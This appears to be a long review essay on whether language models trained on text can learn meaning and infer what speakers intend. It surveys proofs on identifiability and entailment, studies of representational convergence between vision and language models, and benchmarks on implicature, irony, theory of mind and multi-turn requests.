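Nearly all dropped pronouns seem to be recoverable from the surrounding text. *Recovering Dropped Pronouns in Chinese Conversations via Modeling Their Referents* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports that 97% of the dropped pronouns in its data can be inferred from the five sentences before and the two after. The conversations came from text messages, phone calls and an online question-and-answer site, so the figure may not apply exactly to television. But it is far higher than the figure of about 26% for a single subtitle line.

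A model can have the context and still fail to use it. In *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?*, Li, Chen and He (2026) tested seven models on 172 documents containing 3,607 dropped pronouns. Most scores were between 20% and 40%. When they marked where a pronoun had been dropped and asked what it referred to, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, was right 32% of the time. Human judges found that even the best translator, DeepSeek-V3.2, rendered fewer than 44% of the dropped pronouns correctly in English.

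Some of these tasks require grammatical analysis that trained linguists also find difficult, and the models tested are well behind the best models of late 2026. Still, missing information can't explain most of these failures if the documents resembled the conversations that Yang and colleagues studied. The results fit the compute view better, because the larger of the three Qwen models that Li and colleagues tested did better on most tasks.

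### Learning from many messages

Cheng and Cotterell also conclude that, in training, "what one cannot represent, one cannot learn". This is true of the intention behind one particular utterance, but a model might still learn how people's words relate to their intentions. Their theorem assumes a decoder that already knows this relationship perfectly, and their experiments trained decoders on examples labeled with the true meaning. The theorem shows that even this knowledge may not be enough to interpret one message, but it doesn't address whether a model could learn it from text.

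A small example shows the difference. Suppose a building site's log never states why the builder shouted "Slab!", but each entry records three clues: the next word he said, what his assistant did and whether the crane stopped. Each clue points to either a request or a warning, and the clues are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Nobody tells the learner these figures. It can only count how often the clues agree:

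- The next word and the assistant's action agree in 74% of entries.
- The next word and the crane agree in 66%.
- The assistant's action and the crane agree in 62%.

Suppose also that requests and warnings are equally common, that each clue is equally reliable for both, and that the clues are related only through the builder's intention. Then the only better-than-chance accuracies that fit the counts are 90%, 80% and 70%. With enough entries, the learner can learn how reliable each clue is without ever observing an intention.

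The learner will still misread individual shouts. The best rule is to follow the majority of the three clues, which is right about 90% of the time, and more entries won't make it more accurate. The learner also can't tell from the counts alone which group of shouts to call warnings, so it would need other text for that.

*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observved variables* (2008) gives general conditions under which this kind of inference works, using a theorem by Kruskal about tables with three variables. *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) applies the same theorem to label sources that are often wrong, and proves that a learner can usually recover the sources' accuracy without seeing the correct labels. These results show that learning about hidden causes is possible, but they don't show that language models do it, since ordinary text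 is much messier than a log with three clean clues.

Other proofs deal with language more directly. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022), the hidden variable is what each writer believes. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. "The slab is wet and cracked" entails "The slab is cracked", for example. Imagine speakers who pick at random from all the sentences they believe. After saying that the slab is wet and cracked, such a speaker is exactly as likely to say that it is cracked as to repeat the original sentence, since both must be true. "The slab is heavy" will follow less often, because it is sometimes false. If p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with sentence x and then sentence y, then x entails y exactly when

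p(xy) = p(xx)

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen proved a similar result for more realistic speakers, who try to be informative and brief, following Grice's principles. A perfect predictor of their text would contain enough information to work out which sentences entail which, even though it never observed anyone's beliefs. If knowing what follows from a sentence is part of knowing its meaning, this contradicts the strict claim that a system trained on form can learn only form.

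Testing entailment by counting sentences takes a lot of data, however. By one estimate, it would require about 10¹⁰ sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A model that learns entailment from text therefore has to generalize from similar sentences instead of counting.

People are also more repetitive than the proof assumes. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried a version of the test on models including GPT-2 and Llama 2. The proof implies that people avoid saying what already follows from their previous sentence, but the models gave such sentences a higher probability. As a result, the test detected entailment better than chance on general collections of sentences only when it was reversed. Models that predicted text better also did better on the reversed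 test. In samples from books, news and reviews, between about 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences followed logically from the text just before them, hundreds of times more than the theory allows. So text does contain information about entailment, but the theory of how speakers put it there needs revising.

### A proof that learning can fail

Cheng and Cotterell compare their theorem with an earlier negative result about learning. Bender and Koller had accepted that unit tests might give a model some access to what programs do. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues asked whether such tests are enough. They imagined a learner that can find out whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context.

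The learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it appears. It lists all strings in a fixed order and finds the first one that equals the expression, so two expressions with the same value, such as "2+6" and "5+3", always lead to the same string.

The method can fail when values depend on context. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues describe a family of programming languages that differ only in a hidden number m, which may be infinite. A function in each language checks whether a given number is smaller than m. If m is infinite, the function always returns "true". But a learner can ask only finitely many questions, and m could be finite but larger than every number it has tried, so it can't know whether the function always returns "true".

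Anyone who learns from finite experience has this problem. Someone who has watched a crane lift heavier and heavier slabs can't conclude that it could lift any weight. The difficulty disappears if the numbers have a known limit, because the learner can keep halving the range and find m among a million possibilities with 20 questions. The result is a sound warning about exact learning when there is no limit on what might come up, but it gives little reason to expect trouble with ordinary conversation. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder to learn than code.

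Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested the idea by training a GPT-2-style model on lines stating that two logical formulas have the same value, without ever giving the value. A simple classifier using the model's representations could then judge whether two new formulas had the same value with 98.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When they changed the language so that the surrounding formula could reverse a symbol's value, accuracy fell to 79.9%. Each formula still contained everything needed to work out its value, so the drop came from the difficulty of learning the rule, not from missing information.

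The choice of training examples also had a large effect. When trained only on lines that equated different formulas, the classifier did no better than chance. Adding lines that equated each formula with itself raised its accuracy to 92.7%, and adding reversed copies of the original lines brought it to 98.8%. The model had to learn what an equals sign means from the data, including lines that might look redundant to a person who already knows.

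### Which part of the argument survives

Still, no system can recover a particular intention that left no trace in what it receives. Cheng and Cotterell's finite theorem makes this limit precise. But the limit doesn't explain why people do better than AI at some kinds of work, because it applies to people too. A designer who understands a vague request usually knows things that are not in the message, such as which of last year's designs the client hated. An AI system given the same history would have the same limit as the designer.

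The broader claim, that training on text cannot teach a system how words relate to what people mean, is much harder to defend. The proofs about entailment and hidden causes show that it is false under some assumptions, and the tests on real models suggest that it is at least partly wrong in practice.

A narrower claim between these two is that a learner can discover the meaning of a tone of voice from text only if writers describe the tone and its effects, which people who transcribe meetings seldom do. Recordings would then add information that more transcripts of the same kind could not. How much they would add is hard to say, because the experiments with subtitles, color chips and comedy lines all used short utterances that depend heavily on context. None of them measured how much uncertainty about the writer's intention remains after someone reads a long email thread or a full project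 brief.

A system can also reduce its uncertainty by asking questions, which the single-turn theorem does not cover. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) argues that models trained to predict the next token learn to represent, approximately, a mixture of the log-probabilities of hidden concepts given the text so far. If these concepts include what a speaker wants, a model could in principle detect that two readings of a request are about equally likely. It could then ask the client one question, and the answer would supply the missing bit.

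## Whether models' internal representations match the world and human concepts

A model can represent what a client wants only if it also represents the things the client is talking about. Bender and Koller think text alone can't teach this, because nothing on the octopus's cable connects the word "coconut" to coconuts. Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, replied in *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023) that the messages probably do contain the connection. His argument runs roughly as follows:

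1. People mostly talk about the world, so words occur together in patterns that follow how things occur together. Slabs and cranes share building sites, and "slab" and "crane" share paragraphs.
2. A model that predicts text well has to capture these patterns, and it gives similar representations to words with similar patterns.
3. The words in the model therefore form roughly the same shape as the things they refer to, or as images of those things in a vision model. Two structures are isomorphic if every item in one has a partner in the other and all the relations match.
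4. If the shapes are close enough to isomorphic, a program can lay one over the other and find out which word goes with which thing. Researchers had already translated words between languages this way, without a dictionary.

This is a serious reply to the claim that text lacks meaning, because it explains how text could contain the information said to be missing. But it concerns what words refer to, and doesn't show that a transcript reveals why a builder shouted "Slab!" on a particular morning.

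### When words occur together as things do

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a more general version in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They think neural networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects; the training data correspond to the shadows.

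The mathematical part of their case uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose slabs are in view during 20% of moments on a building site, cranes during 10%, and both during 6%. If the two were unrelated, both would be in view 2% of the time. They appear together three times as often as that, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 3, or about 1.1. Huh and colleagues consider learners trained to tell whether two observations occurred close together. With enough data, such a learner arrives at representations in which the similarity of two items equals their PMI plus a constant.

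Now suppose every event produces exactly one photo and one word, and no two events produce the same photo or the same word. The percentages are then the same for photos and words, so a learner that sees only photos and a learner that sees only words will arrive at the same similarities.

Real language breaks this one-to-one rule. A request and a warning are different events, but both can produce the word "Slab!" Huh and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover such cases, and suggest that two models can align only as far as their inputs contain the same information. One of their examples is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph. Writers also leave out what everybody knows, so "black sheep" is a common phrase even though most sheep are white.

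Only measurement can show how closely the patterns in text match those in the world. For colors, the match is fairly close. Language models arrange color words roughly as people perceive the colors, and Huh and colleagues obtained a similar arrangement using data on which colors appear together in images.

### Measuring the shape of a space

A text model might represent a slab with 4,000 numbers and a vision model with 1,000, and the two lists have no numbers in common to compare. Researchers therefore compare the relations among items within each space. In this toy example, each model represents four concepts with two numbers:

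| Concept | Text model | Vision model A | Vision model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray slab | (2, 1) | (1.1, 1) | (1, 1.1) |
| Red brick | (2, −1) | (1.1, −1) | (1, −1.1) |
| Gray cat | (−2, 1) | (−1.1, 1) | (−1, 1.1) |
| Red dog | (−2, −1) | (−1.1, −1) | (−1, −1.1) |

The text model groups the concepts by kind, with the slab 2 units from the brick and 4 from the cat. Vision model A barely does so, with the slab 2 units from the brick and 2.2 from the cat. In vision model B, color matters slightly more, so the slab is 2 units from the cat and 2.2 from the brick.

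One measure compares each item's k nearest neighbors in the two spaces, and the score is the average fraction that the spaces share. With k = 1, the text model scores 1 with vision model A, because they agree on every concept's nearest neighbor, and 0 with vision model B, because they agree on none. For n items in two unrelated spaces, the expected score is k/(n − 1), which is one third here.

The other common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses the sizes of the similarities. The calculation first shifts each space so that its points average to zero, as they already do in the table. The similarity of two concepts is then the product of their first coordinates plus the product of their second coordinates. If K holds one model's similarities and L the other's,

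CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

In the text model, the slab's similarities to the slab, brick, cat and dog are 5, 3, −3 and −5. In vision model A they are 2.21, 0.21, −0.21 and −2.21. The other concepts give the same four pairs of numbers in a different order, so the slab's row is enough to calculate CKA, which is 23.36 / √(68 × 9.86), or about 0.90. In vision model B, 0.21 and −0.21 switch signs, and CKA falls to 0.80.

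Vision models A and B are nearly identical, and their scores on centered kernel alignment (CKA) barely differ, but the neighbor score is 1 for A and 0 for B. Claims that models "converge" can therefore depend heavily on the measure used.

### Agreement between vision and language models

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that could do more tasks had more similar representations. They then gave Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, and measured how many nearest neighbors the two kinds of models' representations had in common. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbors it shared with the vision models.

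But the score reached only 0.16. With ten neighbors per item and 1,024 pairs, the models shared about 1.6 neighbors out of ten, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

Four papers in 2026 examined this evidence and came to different conclusions. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons larger models can appear more similar than they are. CKA rises when representations have more dimensions relative to the number of test items, even if the representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to match by luck.

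To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, repeated the whole search many times, and counted only agreement above what shuffled data usually gave. CKA between vision and language models correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction and at 0.45 afterwards. For shared neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall geometry.

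Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested the neighbor measure on much larger collections. With ten neighbors, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbors of a photo of a car may be other vehicles, and both models can agree. In a large one, the vision model finds cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. Agreement stayed steady when the number of neighbors grew with the collection, at 1% of the items. Koepke and colleagues concluded that text and images lead models to the same broad categories but to different arrangements within them. They also found that alignment with vision stopped rising for the most recent language models.

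*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important contrast is between relations and exact distances. The researchers built the shortest network of links that connects all the items in each space and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap generally grew with the models' size, even after correcting for chance, which suggested agreement beyond small neighborhoods. But agreement on distances was weak. When the researchers gave a shared neighbor only about 39% credit if its distances in the two models differed by 10%, the average score fell to 39% of its original value.

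Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain much of the conflict by showing that these measures test different things. An item's ten nearest neighbors are much closer to it in a set of 15 million items than in a set of 1,024, so at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found comes from comparing items at a finer scale. About 88% of the links that You and colleagues counted as shared join an item to its nearest neighbor, so their global measure mostly repeats a local one.

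Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for chance can hide a real trend when researchers report only the best pair of layers. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the correction did not reverse the trend. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge in their overall geometry.

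Together these results support a modest version of Søgaard's third step. Text contains enough structure for a model to group things much as a vision model does, but there is little evidence that text also provides fine distinctions. Broad categories are enough to know that a ring is more like a bracelet than a bathroom, but practical work such as making prongs that a jeweller could deliver requires precise knowledge of shape.

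### Translating between spaces without examples

If two spaces have the same shape, a program should be able to translate between them without anyone telling it which items correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried this with text encoders, models that turn a passage into a single list of numbers called an embedding. Their method, vec2vec, uses embeddings of a million passages from one encoder and of a million different passages from another. It trains a neural network to translate between the two spaces under several constraints:

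- A second network tries to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
- An embedding translated into the other space and back should end up where it started.
- Passages that were close together before translation should still be close together afterwards.

To test the translator, researchers gave it the embedding of a new passage and checked which of 8,192 real embeddings in the target space was closest to its output.

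| Test | How often the right passage came first |
|---|---|
| Between five text encoders, on text like the training text | 82% to 100% |
| The same translators on medical records | 1% to 100% |
| To or from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions | 0% to 72% |

Some of the perfect scores are unimpressive because encoders built on the same base network were so similar that the right passage ranked first even without translation. Between encoders with different base networks, matching without translation failed completely, while vec2vec still scored at least 82%. But vec2vec needed a lot of data. For one pair of encoders, its accuracy was 81% with 50,000 embeddings from the first encoder and only 1% with 10,000.

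*mini-vec2vec* (2025) went on to do the translation with a linear transformation, which can rotate and stretch a space but not bend it.

These experiments show that different encoders find much the same structure in text. They give much less evidence about whether that structure matches the world, because both spaces come from text. CLIP is the closest to an exception, but its results are much weaker, even though it also learned from captions.

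*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) collects experiments that bear on this more directly. In one, Schnaus and colleagues matched the representations of a vision model with those of a language model without using any paired examples. With only ten categories, a program can check all 3,628,800 ways of pairing them, and the best pairing was sometimes completely correct. A faster method correctly named the objects in pictures from a standard ten-category collection 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Koepke and colleagues object that such successes come from small sets of categories and don't extend to realistic collections.

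Matching words to pictures is easier when a few pairs are already known. Aho and colleagues gave a program two new words and two new pictures and had it choose the pairing that best fitted the known concepts. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and 90% with 83, where guessing would give 50%. If children learn in a similar way, someone has to point at a few things for them, and the structure of language helps them learn the rest.

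Ramidi and Scharp conclude from such studies that independently trained representations of text, images, sound and brain activity share an underlying geometry. They argue that this geometry need not be a fundamental level of reality, since it could also come from the training algorithms, the way human brains process information, or conditions on Earth. People decide what to photograph and write about, so a vision model and a language model could develop similar representations because both learned what people find worth recording.

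That alternative is less damaging to Søgaard's argument than to the Platonic one, because an AI system that works for people mainly needs to share their concepts, whether or not those concepts match reality.

### Comparison with human concepts

Several experiments compare models with people directly. In one, which Ramidi and Scharp describe, Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million judgments from people, a text-only version of ChatGPT and a Gemini model that could also process images. Each judgment was about which of several objects was the odd one out, and together they covered 1,854 objects. For people and for each model, Du and colleagues used the judgments to derive a space with 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret, such as "animal-related". The models' spaces closely resembled the human one.

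Some comparisons with the brain have given weaker results. In one study, He and colleagues recorded brain activity from people listening to stories and measured how similar their responses to different words were. These similarities had a correlation of only about 0.09 with the corresponding similarities in the better of two older language models. Brain recordings are noisy, so a low correlation doesn't prove the representations differ, but it isn't strong evidence that they match.

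Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, studied which parts of a concept are missing from text. They used two sets of human ratings covering about 4,442 words. One set covers features such as how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is. The other covers how strongly people experience a thing through each sense, and how much they use the hands, mouth or other body parts when dealing with it. Language models then rated the same words. According to PolyU, the university that led the study, these models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini.

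The models matched people most closely on features that don't involve the body, less closely on sensory features, and least closely on movement. This pattern fits Harnad's view that words need some connection to perception, though it also shows how much a system can learn without one. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), concluded that language alone can teach a model about emotion and about how easily people can picture something, and suggested that partial access to the senses might be enough for the rest.

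But a model may represent more than its ratings show. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Wu and colleagues substantially improved a model's performance by training it on some of the human sensory and motor ratings. If the gain extends to words outside the training set, the model had probably learned something relevant from text but had not been trained to express it on a rating scale. In that case, part of the gap that Xu and colleagues found comes from how they asked for the ratings.

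The form of the question also affects how closely models match people on abstract concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two psychology experiments with 21 language models, asking them to list properties of abstract concepts. The models' lists differed greatly and consistently from people's, but the models came closer when they rated properties they were given. Because recognizing that a property fits a concept is easier than thinking of it, tests based on ratings may overstate how well a model would do with a vague design brief, where it would have to think of the relevant properties unprompted.

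### Good predictions from poor representations

Søgaard's second step, that a good predictor has to capture the structure of the world, has also faced direct tests. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravitation. The model learned to predict where the planets would go next with great accuracy. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, that force is

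F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The model's forces were wrong. When a program searched for a formula that fitted them, it found a nonsensical law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

The model seems to have learned rules that worked for predicting positions without learning the single law behind them. Similarly, Kepler could describe the orbits of planets decades before Newton explained them. So accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has found the deepest structure in its data. This is less worrying for language models, because text also contains physics textbooks. But people have never written down the rules behind many things, such as which changes will make a design look cluttered, and a language model could learn similar shortcuts in those cases.

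Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), showed that a network can produce perfect output even when its internal representation is messy. They studied small networks that draw a picture by calculating the color of each point. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues then trained other networks in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures.

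The two kinds of network produced almost identical images but represented them very differently. In a Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing a single parameter could open or close the mouth. In the trained network, similar changes distorted unrelated parts of the picture at once. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation and suspect that large models have it too. The experiment can't show that they do, because each network draws just one picture, and representing a mouth separately is more useful in a model that has to handle millions of pictures. Still, since the images were nearly the same, the difference came from how each network had developed. Picbreeder's visitors had no target and kept the pictures they liked, while training pushed the other network toward a finished picture. If large models have the same problem, the learning method would be the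 cause, and better data might not fix it.

The reverse can also happen, with models that have similar representations but use them differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They reported three main results:

- Models were more similar on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA of 0.90) than on problems that most got right (0.83).
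- Early layers were similar (0.88), while later ones were not (0.27).
- A classifier trained to detect from one model's representations whether its answer would be correct also worked on other models, with 66% accuracy. But removing the information it used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers.

Usama and Chang infer that models share a way of encoding their input but not a way of reasoning about it. The evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests. Mathematics showed the opposite pattern, with models more similar on the problems they solved. The classifier was only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. The measurements also come from the last token of each problem, before the models had written any reasoning. Later layers prepare the next token, and different models divide text into different tokens, so some divergence in those layers is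 to be expected.

Their most important result may be that the control models, which had random parameters and had learned nothing, had an average CKA of 0.86 with one another, compared with 0.61 for trained models. If untrained models can score this high, a high CKA between two language models isn't good evidence that they learned the same thing about the world. For the same reason, Usama and Chang's own CKA scores are weak evidence of where understanding fails.

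### One structure, several worlds

Even a perfect match between two structures may not determine what the words refer to. In the toy example, swapping the slab with the brick and the cat with the dog leaves every distance in the text model unchanged. Of the 24 ways to match the four words with four things, four preserve all the distances, so a program that compares only distances cannot tell which of those four is right.

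More data can remove this kind of ambiguity. If we add a fifth concept, crane, at a different distance from each of the other four, only one matching fits. Human vocabulary has thousands of words with very irregular relations, which helps explain why matching without examples can work at all.

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in reply to Bertrand Russell that anyone can define relations with a given structure on any collection that has enough things in it. The octopus's representation of "coconut" might fit the coconuts on the island perfectly, but it would fit a sufficiently detailed film of the island just as well. Structure alone therefore doesn't explain why the word refers to coconuts rather than to pictures of them.

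*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related difficulty that philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal feature of a model becomes active for horses and also for cows seen on a dark night. It could represent horses, with occasional mistakes, or it could correctly represent "a horse or a cow in the dark". Statistics about when the feature is active fit both descriptions, so measures of similarity between models can't show which is right, even if two models share the feature and agree perfectly. The paper suggests looking at what a system uses its representations to do.

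That approach gives a fairly clear answer on a building site. If the assistant brings a brick when the builder wants a slab, the builder sends him back, and the brick counts as a mistake because the job needed a slab. A client can similarly correct a model that acts for them, and those corrections help determine what the model's representations are about. A model that has only read about building sites receives no such corrections.

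## How well current systems work out what people mean

A client's corrections help a model only if it understands them. The texts it learned from reflect people's intentions only indirectly, as Sharoff notes in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). If those texts carry too little information about those intentions, models should do well when speakers state what they want and badly when a listener has to infer it.

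A fair test has to compare the model with people who get the same words, since nobody can interpret a shout without any context. It also has to include the same task stated in full, because a model might understand a request and still be unable to carry it out. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, separate understanding from execution with a formula that amounts to

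P(success | C) = Σ P(success | I) × P(I | C)

Here C is the conversation so far, I is an intention the model might attribute to the user, and the sum runs over all such intentions. Suppose a model carries out 95% of clearly stated requests, picks the right reading of vague ones 60% of the time, and always fails when it picks the wrong one. It will succeed on 57% of vague requests.

Speakers leave part of their meaning unsaid in several ways, and listeners sometimes have to recover from a wrong guess.

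- **Implicature** is meaning that a speaker suggests without stating it. Someone who answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves" means no.
- **Presupposition** is what an utterance takes for granted. "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" takes for granted that a linguist did.
- **Irony** usually conveys the opposite of the words. A father whose children are fighting in the back of the car says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here."
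- **Underspecified instructions** omit details. Nobody can say how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight without knowing how fast he makes snowballs.
- **Repair** fixes a misunderstanding. The assistant brings a short slab, and the builder says, "No, the long one."

### Implied answers, irony and jokes

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested implicature, meaning that is implied rather than stated, with 600 short exchanges. In one, Esther asks Juan to a party on Friday and he replies, "I have to work." For most models, the researchers checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the continuation "which means no" than to "which means yes". People were right 86% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

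Models that had only been pretrained scored about 60% or less. GPT-4, which OpenAI had also tuned to follow instructions, scored 82%, and 86.5% when prompted to write out its reasoning. In one exchange, someone asked whether there was a bus to the station and was told, "You can't rely on it." GPT-4 interpreted this as a no with all six wordings of the prompt. When prompted to write out its reasoning, it correctly interpreted the reply as a yes with five of the six.

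Ruis and colleagues made the cleanest comparison by testing the same 52-billion-parameter Cohere model before and after instruction tuning. With five examples in the prompt, it scored 65% before tuning and 75% after. Kim, Taylor and Kang (2023), in *Is the Pope Catholic?*, suggest that pretraining had already exposed models to many contexts, and that tuning taught them which answers people prefer. If so, pretraining had supplied much of what the models needed. But instruction tuning pairs requests with answers that people wanted, so it may also have supplied some of the missing information.

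*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) compares models with 374 people on multiple-choice questions about seven pragmatic phenomena. In one story, Leslie asks Jane about a man Jane was seen with, and Jane replies, "The latte is unbelievable here." The right answer is that Jane doesn't want to discuss him. The largest models came close to people on some tasks but were weakest on jokes, irony and evasive replies like Jane's. When they were wrong, they mostly chose the literal meaning.

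The models also did reasonably well on most tasks after the researchers scrambled the words of the stories, which suggests the models relied partly on individual words. People might also succeed on some of the scrambled stories, but Hu and colleagues did not test that.

The newest models have nearly solved these older tests. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) reused both sets of questions with small changes. Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 97% on the short stories and scored 86% on the implied answers, about the same as people in the original study. Both sets had been public for years, so the model may have learned from some of the questions.

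Cao and colleagues therefore wrote new questions about dialogue from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and had ten native English speakers also answer them.

| | Jokes | Irony | Evasive or odd replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66% | 85% | 79% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78% | 95% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% | 85% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27% | 48% | 47% |

Gemini beat the human average in every column, even with its built-in reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. Each column has only 20 items. The researchers replaced the characters' names but kept the dialogue, and the right answer to each joke question was the original punchline, so a model that had read the scripts would have an advantage on those questions. It would have no obvious advantage on the irony questions, because the researchers wrote those answers themselves.

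Most of the other models did worse than people, and more of their mistakes came from reading words literally. This was true of 76% of the models' errors on ironic lines from a Chinese sitcom, compared with 15% of people's.

The amount of training text in a language may also matter. On average, the four models from Chinese developers did slightly better in Chinese than in English, while the four from American developers fell from 66% in English to 56% in Chinese. Most of that drop came from the Llama models, whose training mixture was only about 8% multilingual, while Gemini's score barely changed. The developers' methods differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that more data would help.

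*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tests whether models can work out what a question means when the wording stays the same but the situation changes. When a timid guest says "Don't you feel cold?" to a host sitting beside a drafty window, it is a request to close the window. In another setting, it could be an offer to turn on the heater. On 400 hard items, OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, GPT-5 scored 62%, and people averaged 88%.

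This gap probably overstates the real difference between models and people. Arai and Ren kept only items on which at least four of five people agreed, which tends to raise the human score, and they chose many of the hard items because models and people had disagreed on them. The errors still show that a model can misunderstand someone by reading too much into a remark. When an older sibling asked a younger one, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?", a model interpreted the question as an insult, while people took it as an offer of help.

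There is less evidence on presupposition, which is what a sentence takes for granted. For example, "If it rains, the foreman will bring his umbrella" presupposes that he owns one. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026) reports that models in earlier experiments broadly matched human judgments about such sentences, but they did so by using shallow patterns and did not generalize to more complex conditionals.

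### What someone else believes

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. In a common test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. Asked what Sam believes is in the bag, the test-taker should answer chocolate. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, but GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam believed it held chocolate, probably because it had learned how such stories usually go.

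In *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognizing false beliefs and indirect requests, but did badly on faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without knowing it. GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't say whether the speaker knew. It did much better when the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 had drawn the right inference but did not state it, so its original score underestimated its understanding.

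These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. In newer work, *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) presents evidence that models integrate theory of mind with their reasoning about implied meaning. In another newer study, Cao and colleagues prompted models to think about the speaker's state of mind before answering, which raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's English average from 81% to 85% but lowered Gemini's from 93% to 92%. Literal readings then made up a smaller share of the errors and other wrong readings a larger one, since a model can recognize that a speaker means more than they say and still misunderstand what they mean.

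### Requests that arrive in pieces

In all these tests, a model gets a finished exchange and has to work out what somebody else meant. Chatbot users, by contrast, often start with a vague request and add details later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) imitated this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In a problem about making snowballs, a simulated user first asked how long Jay needed, then revealed in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60 and loses two every 15 minutes.

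"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were 39% lower on average when the models got an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they got it all in one. When they got the same pieces together as a list, they kept 95% of their original score, so splitting the instruction had not lost much information.

The decline came mostly from unreliability. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. The models' best results fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled. A model that sometimes succeeds after receiving all the details in pieces has enough information to succeed. The researchers found that models often answered before they had all the details, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then kept relying on their early answers.

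Repeating the request did not fully fix this. When the simulated user restated every detail at the end, GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 77%, still below the 91% it scored when the same list opened a new conversation. The model had little left to infer about what the user wanted, so its own earlier answers seem to have lowered its score. This is also a problem for the formula that Liu and colleagues use, which assumes that the rest of the conversation makes no difference once a model knows the user's intention.

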